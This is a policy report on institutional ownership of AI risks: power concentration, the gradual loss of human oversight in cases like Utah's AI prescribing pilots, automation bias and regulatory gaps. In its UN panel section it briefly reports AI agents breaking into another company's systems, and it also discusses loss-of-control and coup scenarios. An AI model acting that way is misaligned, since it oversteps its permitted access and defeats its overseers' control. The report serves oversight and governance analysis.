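The bodies in the table meet some of the four conditions for ownership, and companies' market power comes closest to meeting all of them.

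| | Measures it | Reports on it | Can act on it | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' market power | Competition authorities, in studies and individual cases | They publish decisions and some studies | They can challenge mergers and unfair conduct; the CMA and the Commission can also set rules for designated companies | Authorities answer to courts and legislatures for their decisions |
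| Companies' political power | Registers record lobbying and donations, but not governments' dependence on a supplier | Election regulators and legislatures publish the records | Regulators can punish breaches of the rules on money and disclosure | No named body |
| A small group using AI to replace soldiers and officials | No regular measure | No regular report | Legislatures and defence ministries, through law and purchasing | No named body |
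| Governments' leverage over citizens | Inventories of AI use, audits and court cases | Partly, with most secret uses left out | Courts and legislatures | Governments, at elections |
| Governments' leverage over other states | No regular measure | No regular report | The government that has the leverage | No duty to the countries affected |

A single body that met all four conditions would be an improvement for managing risks to jobs or skills, but it might be a new danger if it also oversaw the concentration of power. Anyone planning a coup would want to control an agency that could break up AI companies and inspect the army's software. It is safer to split responsibility among several bodies that can check one another, as long as one of them has a duty to measure the overall concentration of power.

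National auditors are well placed to measure this. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office already examine how departments spend money, and both report to the legislature rather than to ministers or the president. For each essential public service, they could publish how many companies supply its AI and how long replacing one would take. For the police and the armed forces, they could also report how many people must agree before an AI system uses force, and who can change its instructions. Some of the detail would have to go to a legislative committee in secret. The auditors could not order changes, but a legislature could refuse to fund any system that let one person both give orders and change the rules for refusing them.

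## Does anyone own the gradual loss of human oversight?

Government AI institutes study how people might lose control of AI suddenly and against their will. People can also choose to give up control gradually, by letting AI make more kinds of decisions or checking its decisions less often. Each step may be lawful and sensible. In October 2026 Utah began a small handover like this, and much of the paperwork is public.

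### A prescription without a doctor's visit

On 5 October, the start-up Nolla Health began using AI to assess acne and prescribe treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their faces, which the AI analyses before recommending a medicine. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxed the state's rules for Nolla for 12 months. The agreement adds that this is not an endorsement.

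*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a three-stage pilot in which doctors do less as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients and that oversight would then become less rigorous.

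The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets stricter conditions. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to move to the next stage only if the AI agrees with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a "hard stop", such as a patient who is pregnant or under 18. Doctors then review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. In the last stage, they audit at least 10 per cent a month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. So there are several possible answers to how closely doctors would watch the 700th patient.

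There is a good case for each step. The AI is allowed to prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and patients can ask to speak to a doctor at any hour. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for melanoma. If doctors nearly always agree with the AI, paying them to check its decisions has little benefit.

But a short trial can miss rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 patients included no such mistake. Fadul also points to more than 10,000 cases that Nolla tested beforehand. That is a far larger sample, although test cases may not include patients who leave something out of their medical history.

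The other difficulty is returning to full review by doctors. Nolla must do this after a severe adverse event, and must tell the state within 24 hours. Suppose the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a day and a doctor needs three minutes to check one. Checking them all would take about 13 doctors working eight-hour days, but checking a tenth would take fewer than two. A company in the last stage has little reason to keep the other 11 on its payroll. If something went wrong, it would have to find them quickly or leave its patients without the service.

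### Who would notice if everyone did this?

In January 2026 Utah started the first of these pilots, letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The board wrote that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and it urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

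The state did not suspend the pilot. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that doctors were still authorising every renewal. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Testers hired to attack the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

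Supervision has since become tighter in some respects. Doctronic could originally have moved to the next stage after 250 renewals in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. After that, about 10 per cent of renewals go to a random safety check, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The office has also removed two drugs from the approved list, and the licensing board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office before approval. The Utah case is some evidence that a handover can be slowed or adjusted when a professional body objects in public.

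Efforts to relax rules for AI are also spreading. Three new pilots in Utah could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created similar schemes for relaxing rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and Wyoming is preparing one, according to Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

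Utah at least knows where it has reduced supervision, because companies need its permission. The office receives monthly reports, audits them and reports to the legislature every year. Most organisations need no such permission. An insurer that used to read every claim can start reading one in 20, and a university can do the same with applications. Each would know about its own change, and a regulator might learn of several in its sector, but the regulator would have no reason to consider them alongside changes in hospitals, banks and benefits offices.

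Even after someone notices a loss of human oversight, a government can be slow to respond, as happened in Australia. In 2016 it expanded a welfare scheme, later known as Robodebt, that estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but officials no longer checked each discrepancy. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. An ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017, but the government kept using the method until late 2019, when it faced defeat in court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

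### Rules that require a person

The most detailed rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education, policing and public benefits. A developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on that output), ignore or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing and border control.

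A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matters in the benefits office, where the software may have a working "reject" button that reviewers don't have time to use. But the Act sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

It also doesn't apply yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Organisations that install AI in the meantime can settle into a way of working before anyone has to test whether their overseers can do the job.

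Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", organisations can try to avoid the rule by adding an official who signs whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though someone at the lender formally makes the choice.

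Britain inherited the same article and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most decisions that significantly affect people without human involvement. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions using sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and challenge it, and have a human reconsider it if they ask.

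The British Act improves on the old wording by defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone should not be enough. But the safeguards apply only when meaningful involvement is missing, and the organisation itself first judges whether it is. If it decides that its hurried reviewers are meaningfully involved, it need not offer the safeguards, and an applicant who doesn't know how the office works would find it hard to dispute that.

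In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A use can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the output. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring, trained operators, suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

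These rules exclude national security systems and don't bind state governments, which run unemployment insurance and much of the health programme for people on low incomes. They also don't cover Nolla.

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions is more explicit about when a person can step aside. It sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. A system can decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. This reserves officials' time for the cases where a mistake would do most harm, provided that they use it to examine those cases.

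### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

All these rules assume that a competent person with authority will notice when AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans. The radiologists saw suggestions that they were told came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
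|---|---|---|
| Limited | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer, so they might behave differently in a hospital. Still, they were specialists doing work they had trained for, and the AI Act could hardly require better-qualified overseers.

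As AI makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. People stopped looking sooner when tools were rarer. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

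If reviewers of AI behaved in the same way, cutting its error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the share of errors they missed from 16 per cent to 30 per cent. Missed errors would still fall from 1.6 per cent of all cases (16 per cent of 10 per cent) to 0.3 per cent (30 per cent of 1 per cent), so a manager would be right to welcome the better system. The danger is that reviewers used to finding nothing will also miss a sudden change, such as a faulty update that makes the AI reject every applicant with a foreign address.

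Workers sometimes catch an automated tool's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them of the fault. They could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and with the family's records, whereas a reviewer who sees only an AI's summary of a file has nothing to check it against.

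There is also some reason to doubt that public officials simply defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. That is reassuring about machines in particular, but officials who defer equally to algorithms and human experts would still not be checking much of the advice they receive.

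Adding a person does not reliably improve decisions either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better. The argument for removing the human will get stronger one job at a time as AI improves and becomes better than people at more jobs.

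Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they gave people oversight tasks they mostly could not perform, while making flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green proposed that agencies show that a system is suitable, and that the planned oversight works, before using the system. The hotline suggests that he is too pessimistic about reviewers who have independent information and time to use it. But his remedy fits the evidence well, because whether review works depends on details that a general legal duty does not specify.

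### Thirteen regulators and an unanswered report

In Britain, no organisation has the job of checking those details everywhere. At least 13 regulators have remits that include AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who wants a law on AI, goes too far when he argues that so many regulators without AI expertise amount to none at all (Holmes, in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*), since the data protection regulator can already fine an organisation that ignores the rules on automated decisions. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum comes closest to co-ordinating the regulators, but its four members cover data protection, competition, financial conduct and communications, and none is responsible for medicine, policing or benefits.

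The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, pointed out this lack of co-ordination in its September 2026 report. It also criticised large technology companies' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their products, though these organisations are often less able to spot or prevent risks.

On human oversight, its position is clearer than the law's. The mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not enough to count as meaningful involvement, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wants Parliament to strengthen the rules on automated decisions and to pass an AI Bill that would:

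- sort AI systems by risk, with lighter duties for harmless uses;
- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- make developers, suppliers and users of AI all check for unacceptable risks;
- require organisations to say when and how they use AI in significant decisions;
- ban some uses outright, after a public consultation;
- create a single, independent regulator to monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

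The proposed ban would extend to very powerful AI that could cause widespread harm and evade human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee deals with both the sudden and the gradual loss of control, but through different parts of the Bill. Prior approval has a weakness when control is lost gradually. A regulator might approve a system with one reviewer for every 20 decisions a day, and the office using it could raise that number to 2,000 after approval. The new body's duty to monitor AI in use would therefore matter more than its power to approve it.

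Regulators warned the committee that legal powers would not be enough without money and closer co-operation. A central regulator would also know less than a medical regulator about conditions such as acne. It could leave specialist judgements to the specialists and still ask each of them the same questions about how many decisions people review and how well they review them.

The government had two months to respond, until 14 November. It had still not published a response when campaigners and academics protested to the prime minister in the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which Open Rights Group posted on 1 December.

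### The Manchester Compact and a quarrel over who decides

By then the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had made human control a theme of his foreign policy. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree on the principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four proposed guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI does good and is kept from bad actors.

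Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That would be a sudden, or at least fast, loss of oversight. The first guardrail could also cover a benefits office, where somebody ought to be able to tell when the system is going wrong. But the announcement mentions the Department for Work and Pensions, which decides millions of people's benefits, only as the victim of a recent cyberattack.

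Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This could matter because a prime minister can ask every department the same question and expect an answer. But the committee's stated purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, and the announcement doesn't require it to measure or publish anything. Ministers who want AI to shorten waiting times may not welcome evidence that reviewers have stopped reading its output.

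Five days earlier, AI companies had begun disputing whether people should hand decisions to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

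Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that letting it govern society is different from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction holds for a single car, since a passenger who lets software drive has not given it any say over traffic law. It works less well for public decisions. Assessing one benefit claim is a task, but assessing all of them determines in practice how strictly the state applies its rules, especially where the law leaves room for judgement. If officials stop reviewing the results, AI will have taken over part of government without anyone proposing it. Wang and Altman support human control in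 principle, but their companies also sell AI that does tasks for people, so in practice they differ little from Anthropic.

### What it would take to count

No public body in Britain, the United States or the EU appears to count how many public decisions AI now makes without effective review. Governments count systems instead. The American inventory lists 3,611 uses by agency. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, many public authorities will have to register the systems they use, though entries on policing and migration will go into a non-public part of the database.

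Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closer, because its template has departments report how often they use a tool and how people review its results. Departments were slow to comply at first. The Commons Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025, nearly a year after the government had made the standard compulsory for them. A record also describes how review is meant to work, so it can't show that a reviewer's time for each file has fallen from 20 minutes to the 14 seconds that 2,000 files in an eight-hour day allow.

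A useful count would be of decisions rather than systems, since one system may make ten decisions a year and another ten million. It would cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, a category that data protection law already uses. For each type of decision, the office would record how many decisions AI made or recommended, how many of those a person looked at and for how long, and how often that person changed the result.

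If reviewers overturn only one recommendation in 1,000, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. Airport security tests its screening operators by sometimes inserting a false image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and recording whether they spot it. A benefits office could similarly add files with known errors to its reviewers' work, and remove them before they affected a real claimant. A hundred such files would be enough to measure a catch rate of 80 per cent to within about eight percentage points.

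Two offices could both truthfully report that humans had reviewed every decision, yet let through very different numbers of errors. Suppose each makes a million AI-assisted decisions a year, 2 per cent of them wrong, and a person signs every one. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the first office and 10 per cent in the second, 4,000 errors get through in the first and 18,000 in the second.

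Staff may dislike being tested this way, and a manager could use poor results to blame reviewers for an impossible workload. Publishing figures for each office rather than each person would reduce that problem. The figures should also show how many trained people could take over if the system had to stop, because error counts don't show whether an office could still work without AI.

### Owners of pilots, systems and complaints

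| | Measures it | Reports on it | Can act on it | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | The AI policy office tracks agreement between doctors and AI, within its own pilots | It publishes the agreements and reports to the legislature every year | With the licensing division, it can set conditions; it can end a pilot at any time | The office answers to the legislature, for its pilots only |
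| United States, federal | Agencies list their uses of AI, not decisions without effective review | They publish most of the lists | OMB sets rules, and agencies must stop high-impact uses that break them | Each agency answers for its own systems |
| Britain | Departments describe planned review, not how well it works | They publish a record for each tool | The data protection regulator can enforce the rules on automated decisions | Ministers answer for their own departments, and nobody for the total |
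| European Union | No count; registration of high-risk systems starts with the postponed rules | Part of the register will be public | Data protection authorities now; market regulators when the high-risk rules apply | Authorities answer for enforcement, and nobody for the total |

Utah's office comes closest to meeting all four conditions, though only for the few products it has agreed to supervise. The legislature told it to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and an office that arranges a pilot has some reason to hope the pilot succeeds. Outside critics are therefore valuable. Utah has had several, including the licensing board and the campaign group Public Citizen, whose *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected that renewing a prescription is not merely administrative.

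Data protection authorities have the widest reach in Europe because the same law covers banks, employers, hospitals and benefits offices. In Britain, that makes the data protection regulator the most natural body to collect figures on human review. At present it can ask whether one organisation's reviewers are meaningfully involved in one kind of decision, but it has no duty to find out whether people are reviewing less each year across all organisations.

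## Does anyone watch the four effects together?

Even if a diligent body were responsible for each effect, those bodies might miss how the effects reinforce one another. Suppose a finance ministry notices that income tax receipts have fallen by 2 per cent, a competition authority finds that one company supplies AI to most other ministries, and a data protection regulator learns that benefits officers spend less time on each file. Each could reasonably treat its own finding as a modest problem and would have no reason to ask whether ministries had turned to cheaper AI because tax receipts fell, or whether officers were reading less because of the AI.

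British banks have a smaller version of this problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) examines financial firms' reliance on a few suppliers of AI models and computing power. If a widely used model failed, many firms would be in trouble at once, but no single firm can fully see how much the others rely on the same supplier. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to look for risks to the whole financial system, and it has identified this concentration as a possible one. It can draw on data that banks must supply, and it can tell financial regulators to follow a recommendation or explain why they won't. A body that watched the four effects together would need similar access to data and similar power to require a response to its recommendations.

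### How the effects could form a chain

In one possible chain of effects, AI reduces what workers earn, so governments collect less tax from them. Short of money, governments come to depend on a few AI companies, and officials hand more decisions to those companies' systems. Citizens then ask the same systems whether the government is doing a good job. This is a concrete version of the gradual disempowerment argument, and some of its links have much better evidence than others.

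Governments depend on taxing pay. Across the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions raise about half of all tax revenue, though some of that income tax falls on investment income. It is less certain that AI will reduce labour's share of income. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital, but that economists disagree about how far wages and employment will fall.

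Even a large shift of income from workers to capital need not reduce a government's revenue. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 35 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, and workers receive 60 per cent of national income. The government collects 29 per cent of national income. If the workers' share falls to 50 per cent, it collects 27.5 per cent, which is about 5 per cent less revenue. But if AI also makes the economy 6 per cent larger, the government collects slightly more than before, without raising the tax on capital. So revenue falls only if growth is slow and governments don't change their tax rates.

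The idea that losing tax revenue would make governments depend on a few AI companies is mostly conjecture. A government short of money might replace staff with cheaper AI, but it might also put off buying new systems or use free models. It could become dependent in another way if AI companies paid a growing share of its tax revenue, as oil companies do in some states. No public body regularly measures how much governments depend on particular AI suppliers, so nobody can check whether poorer governments depend on them more.

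There is better evidence that officials would delegate too much once they had AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. A benefits officer with 2,000 files a day has a strong reason to avoid extra effort. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats AI built into government, finance or law enforcement as a separate level of systemic risk, because it can make the institution more fragile. But the experiment did not involve officials, and governments don't count the decisions they have stopped reviewing.

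People already use chatbots to learn about politics, and chatbots can influence what they think. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. But the claim that citizens would therefore fail to notice a badly run state is conjecture. Many models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, so they might agree with a government's critics as well as its supporters. People can also notice some failures without a chatbot, such as when their benefit payments stop.

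The separate effects therefore have more evidence behind them than the connections between them. Even weak connections could matter, though, if the end of the chain fed back into its beginning. For example, citizens who trust AI's account of events might press less hard for policies that protect wages, which would make the chain a loop of five links. If each link passes on 80 per cent of any change, about a third of the original change comes back after going once round the loop, and the total settles at about 1.5 times the original. If each passes on 95 per cent instead, the total is about 4.4 times the original, but someone who watched only one link would see it strengthen by less than a fifth.

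Nobody has measured these percentages. Bengio and colleagues consider a related possibility, that losses of individual autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They call this highly speculative and say researchers lack methods to detect or measure such combined effects.

### Scientific reports that nobody has to answer

The *International AI Safety Report*, which might seem the natural place to bring the effects together, now covers them more narrowly. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) had six chapters on systemic risks, covering the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The 2026 edition has two, on the labour market and on human autonomy.

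The new chapter on autonomy covers much of epistemic dependence, including lost skills and automation bias, but market concentration no longer has a chapter. The 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of subjects it has dropped, without mentioning market concentration. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw even includes "concentration of power" among the challenges the edition reviews. A reader who wanted chapters on jobs, dependence and market power would need both editions.

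The report deliberately focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty was thought to be greatest, to complement a new United Nations panel with a broader scope. That is a sensible division of labour for two scientific bodies, but it separates the study of the most advanced models from the study of society, and the chain above involves both.

The report reviews published research and gives no one the power to demand data. It lists missing data among the main gaps in the evidence, because few studies can link people's use of AI to their pay or employment, and outside researchers have limited access to records of how people use chatbots. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so no government has to reply to its findings. Avoiding recommendations probably helps to keep countries as different as China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia involved. The United States nominated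 a Commerce Department official to advise on the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition does not name it among the countries that nominated advisers.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a wider view. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its 40 experts come from all regions. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its first report covered seven areas, including the economy, human rights and democracy, individual autonomy, and the management and governance of AI. All four effects could fit within these areas. The panel also warned governments that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That warning applies especially to slow effects, because clear evidence of them takes the longest to appear.

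Yet the panel devoted its first thematic brief to a sudden event. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. By that definition, the benefits office has not lost control, since a manager could still switch off its software. The panel's choice is easy to defend, because the incident was serious and recent and left a record to examine. But the choice suggests that a broad remit will not by itself draw experts' attention to slow effects.

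The General Assembly asked the panel to assess existing research without prescribing policy. The panel reports every year to a meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it cannot make companies supply data or governments respond. Its mandate also excludes military AI, and with it the most dangerous form of power concentration. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels depend on a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. A panel that fails to satisfy both loses its authority. Giving the panel the power to demand replies from governments might upset that balance.

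The OECD is better placed than either to test the chain's early links. It collects its members' figures on employment, wages, tax revenue and adult skills, and its committees cover competition and public administration. It could compare countries that adopt AI quickly with those that adopt it slowly to see whether their labour tax revenue diverges. However, governments supply these statistics by agreement, and the OECD's recommendations on AI do not bind them.

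The OECD has less influence over companies. Its reporting framework for AI developers and other organisations, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, is voluntary. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 organisations took part in the first round, and that reviewers found the answers too general to compare or verify. A second version, released in May 2026, has more precise questions, including some on systemic risks. But none of them covers which AI risks an organisation is exposed to, or which of its safeguards deals with which risk, so a company could complete the form without mentioning jobs, dependence or power.

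### National bodies with a wide view

Britain's National Risk Register covers emergencies such as floods, pandemics and power cuts, each with a lead government department. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each emergency and estimate its likelihood over the next five years, or two years for a malicious act. This method suits an AI-assisted cyberattack but fits the four effects poorly, because a decline in officials' ability to check a computer's decisions, for example, has no start date.

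The government has recognised this difficulty and distinguishes acute risks, which the register covers, from chronic ones, which wear away the economy or way of life over many years. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which puts AI alongside long-term problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. It is the most suitable British document for covering the chain, because it already brings economic, social and technological risks together. But it is a planning aid. It gives the Cabinet Office no new powers to obtain data from AI companies, and no minister has to explain to Parliament why a chronic risk has grown.

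The AI Taskforce, led by the minister for AI, and the new Cabinet committee on AI could in principle bring together what different departments know. Ministers can ask other departments for information without a new law. But the government does not appear to have given the taskforce powers over companies or required any department to respond to its findings. A taskforce can also end when the minister who runs it leaves.

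The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has stronger powers than any of these bodies. It works for Congress, has a legal right to federal agencies' records, and can go to court if an agency withholds them. Agencies can refuse to follow its recommendations, but the head of an agency that receives one must tell Congress within 180 days what the agency has done or plans to do about it.

Those powers mostly don't extend beyond government. In an April 2025 assessment of generative AI, the GAO considered effects on workers, false information and national security together. It had difficulty reaching firm conclusions, partly because private developers don't disclose some important technical information. It gave policymakers options instead of formal recommendations, so no agency had to reply. The GAO could still examine the middle of the chain, though Congress doesn't appear to have asked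 it to. It could find out which agencies have cut staff, which AI suppliers they now rely on and how closely people check the results.

| Body | Which effects it covers | Can it demand data? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Chapters on jobs and autonomy, none on market concentration | No | No, and it makes no recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | Potentially all four, outside military uses | No | No, though governments discuss its reports |
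| OECD | Statistics relevant to jobs, tax and skills, and work on competition | Members supply it by agreement; companies volunteer | No |
| Britain's risk register and *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Emergencies in the first, long-term risks in the second | From departments, not from AI companies | Lead departments plan for emergencies; nobody must answer for a chronic risk |
| Britain's AI Taskforce | Work, and potentially the rest | It can ask departments | No published duty |
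| US Government Accountability Office | Any federal programme, and wider effects if Congress asks | Yes, from federal agencies | Agencies must reply to formal recommendations |

### How experts rank the risks

The survey of 272 specialists by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest recent attempt to compare AI risks. The specialists came from 37 countries, though mostly from Europe and North America, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

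Each of the four effects has a near equivalent among the risks in the survey. Power centralization ranked fourth of 24 for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order among them means little. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5 per cent picked power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

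The panel gave five risks, including "Inequality and unemployment", more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical measures. One panel member pointed out that the bar for catastrophe was low. If a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's pay, the loss would reach the $100 billion threshold, even in a country that was prospering overall. "Loss of human agency", the closest match to the gradual loss of oversight, was not in the top five for either severity or concern.

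The scale may also have led to higher scores for sudden harms. Saeri and colleagues warn that panel members could probably picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social or economic change, which might have affected their scores. A more important limit for the chain is that the panel rated each risk separately. Panel members were not asked how likely several catastrophes were to happen together, though Saeri and colleagues think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

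Some panel members made the connections themselves in written comments. One imagined people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, which made people worse at thinking critically and gave the owners more influence. Another feared that a few companies would take over most jobs, leaving governments with falling tax receipts, large deficits and unrest. A third listed a shrinking tax base among the ways AI could harm governments, but rated governments' exposure as only medium. These comments show that specialists have thought of the chain, but they are not evidence that it is happening.

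### Responsibility without a duty

The panel rated governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI as highly responsible for almost every risk. It considered members of the public among the most vulnerable and mostly rated their responsibility 2 or 3 out of 5.

Not everyone agreed. On job losses, one panel member argued that the makers of solar panels are not responsible for unemployed coal miners, and that a company selling chatbots is likewise not responsible for call-centre workers who lose their jobs. On this view, the duty belongs to the employer who adopts the technology, or to unions and governments. The analogy has some force, because the employer decides whether to dismiss people or retrain them. It is weaker for a developer that markets its product as a replacement for staff. Saeri and colleagues think such disagreements are mainly about values, so better data would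 not settle them.

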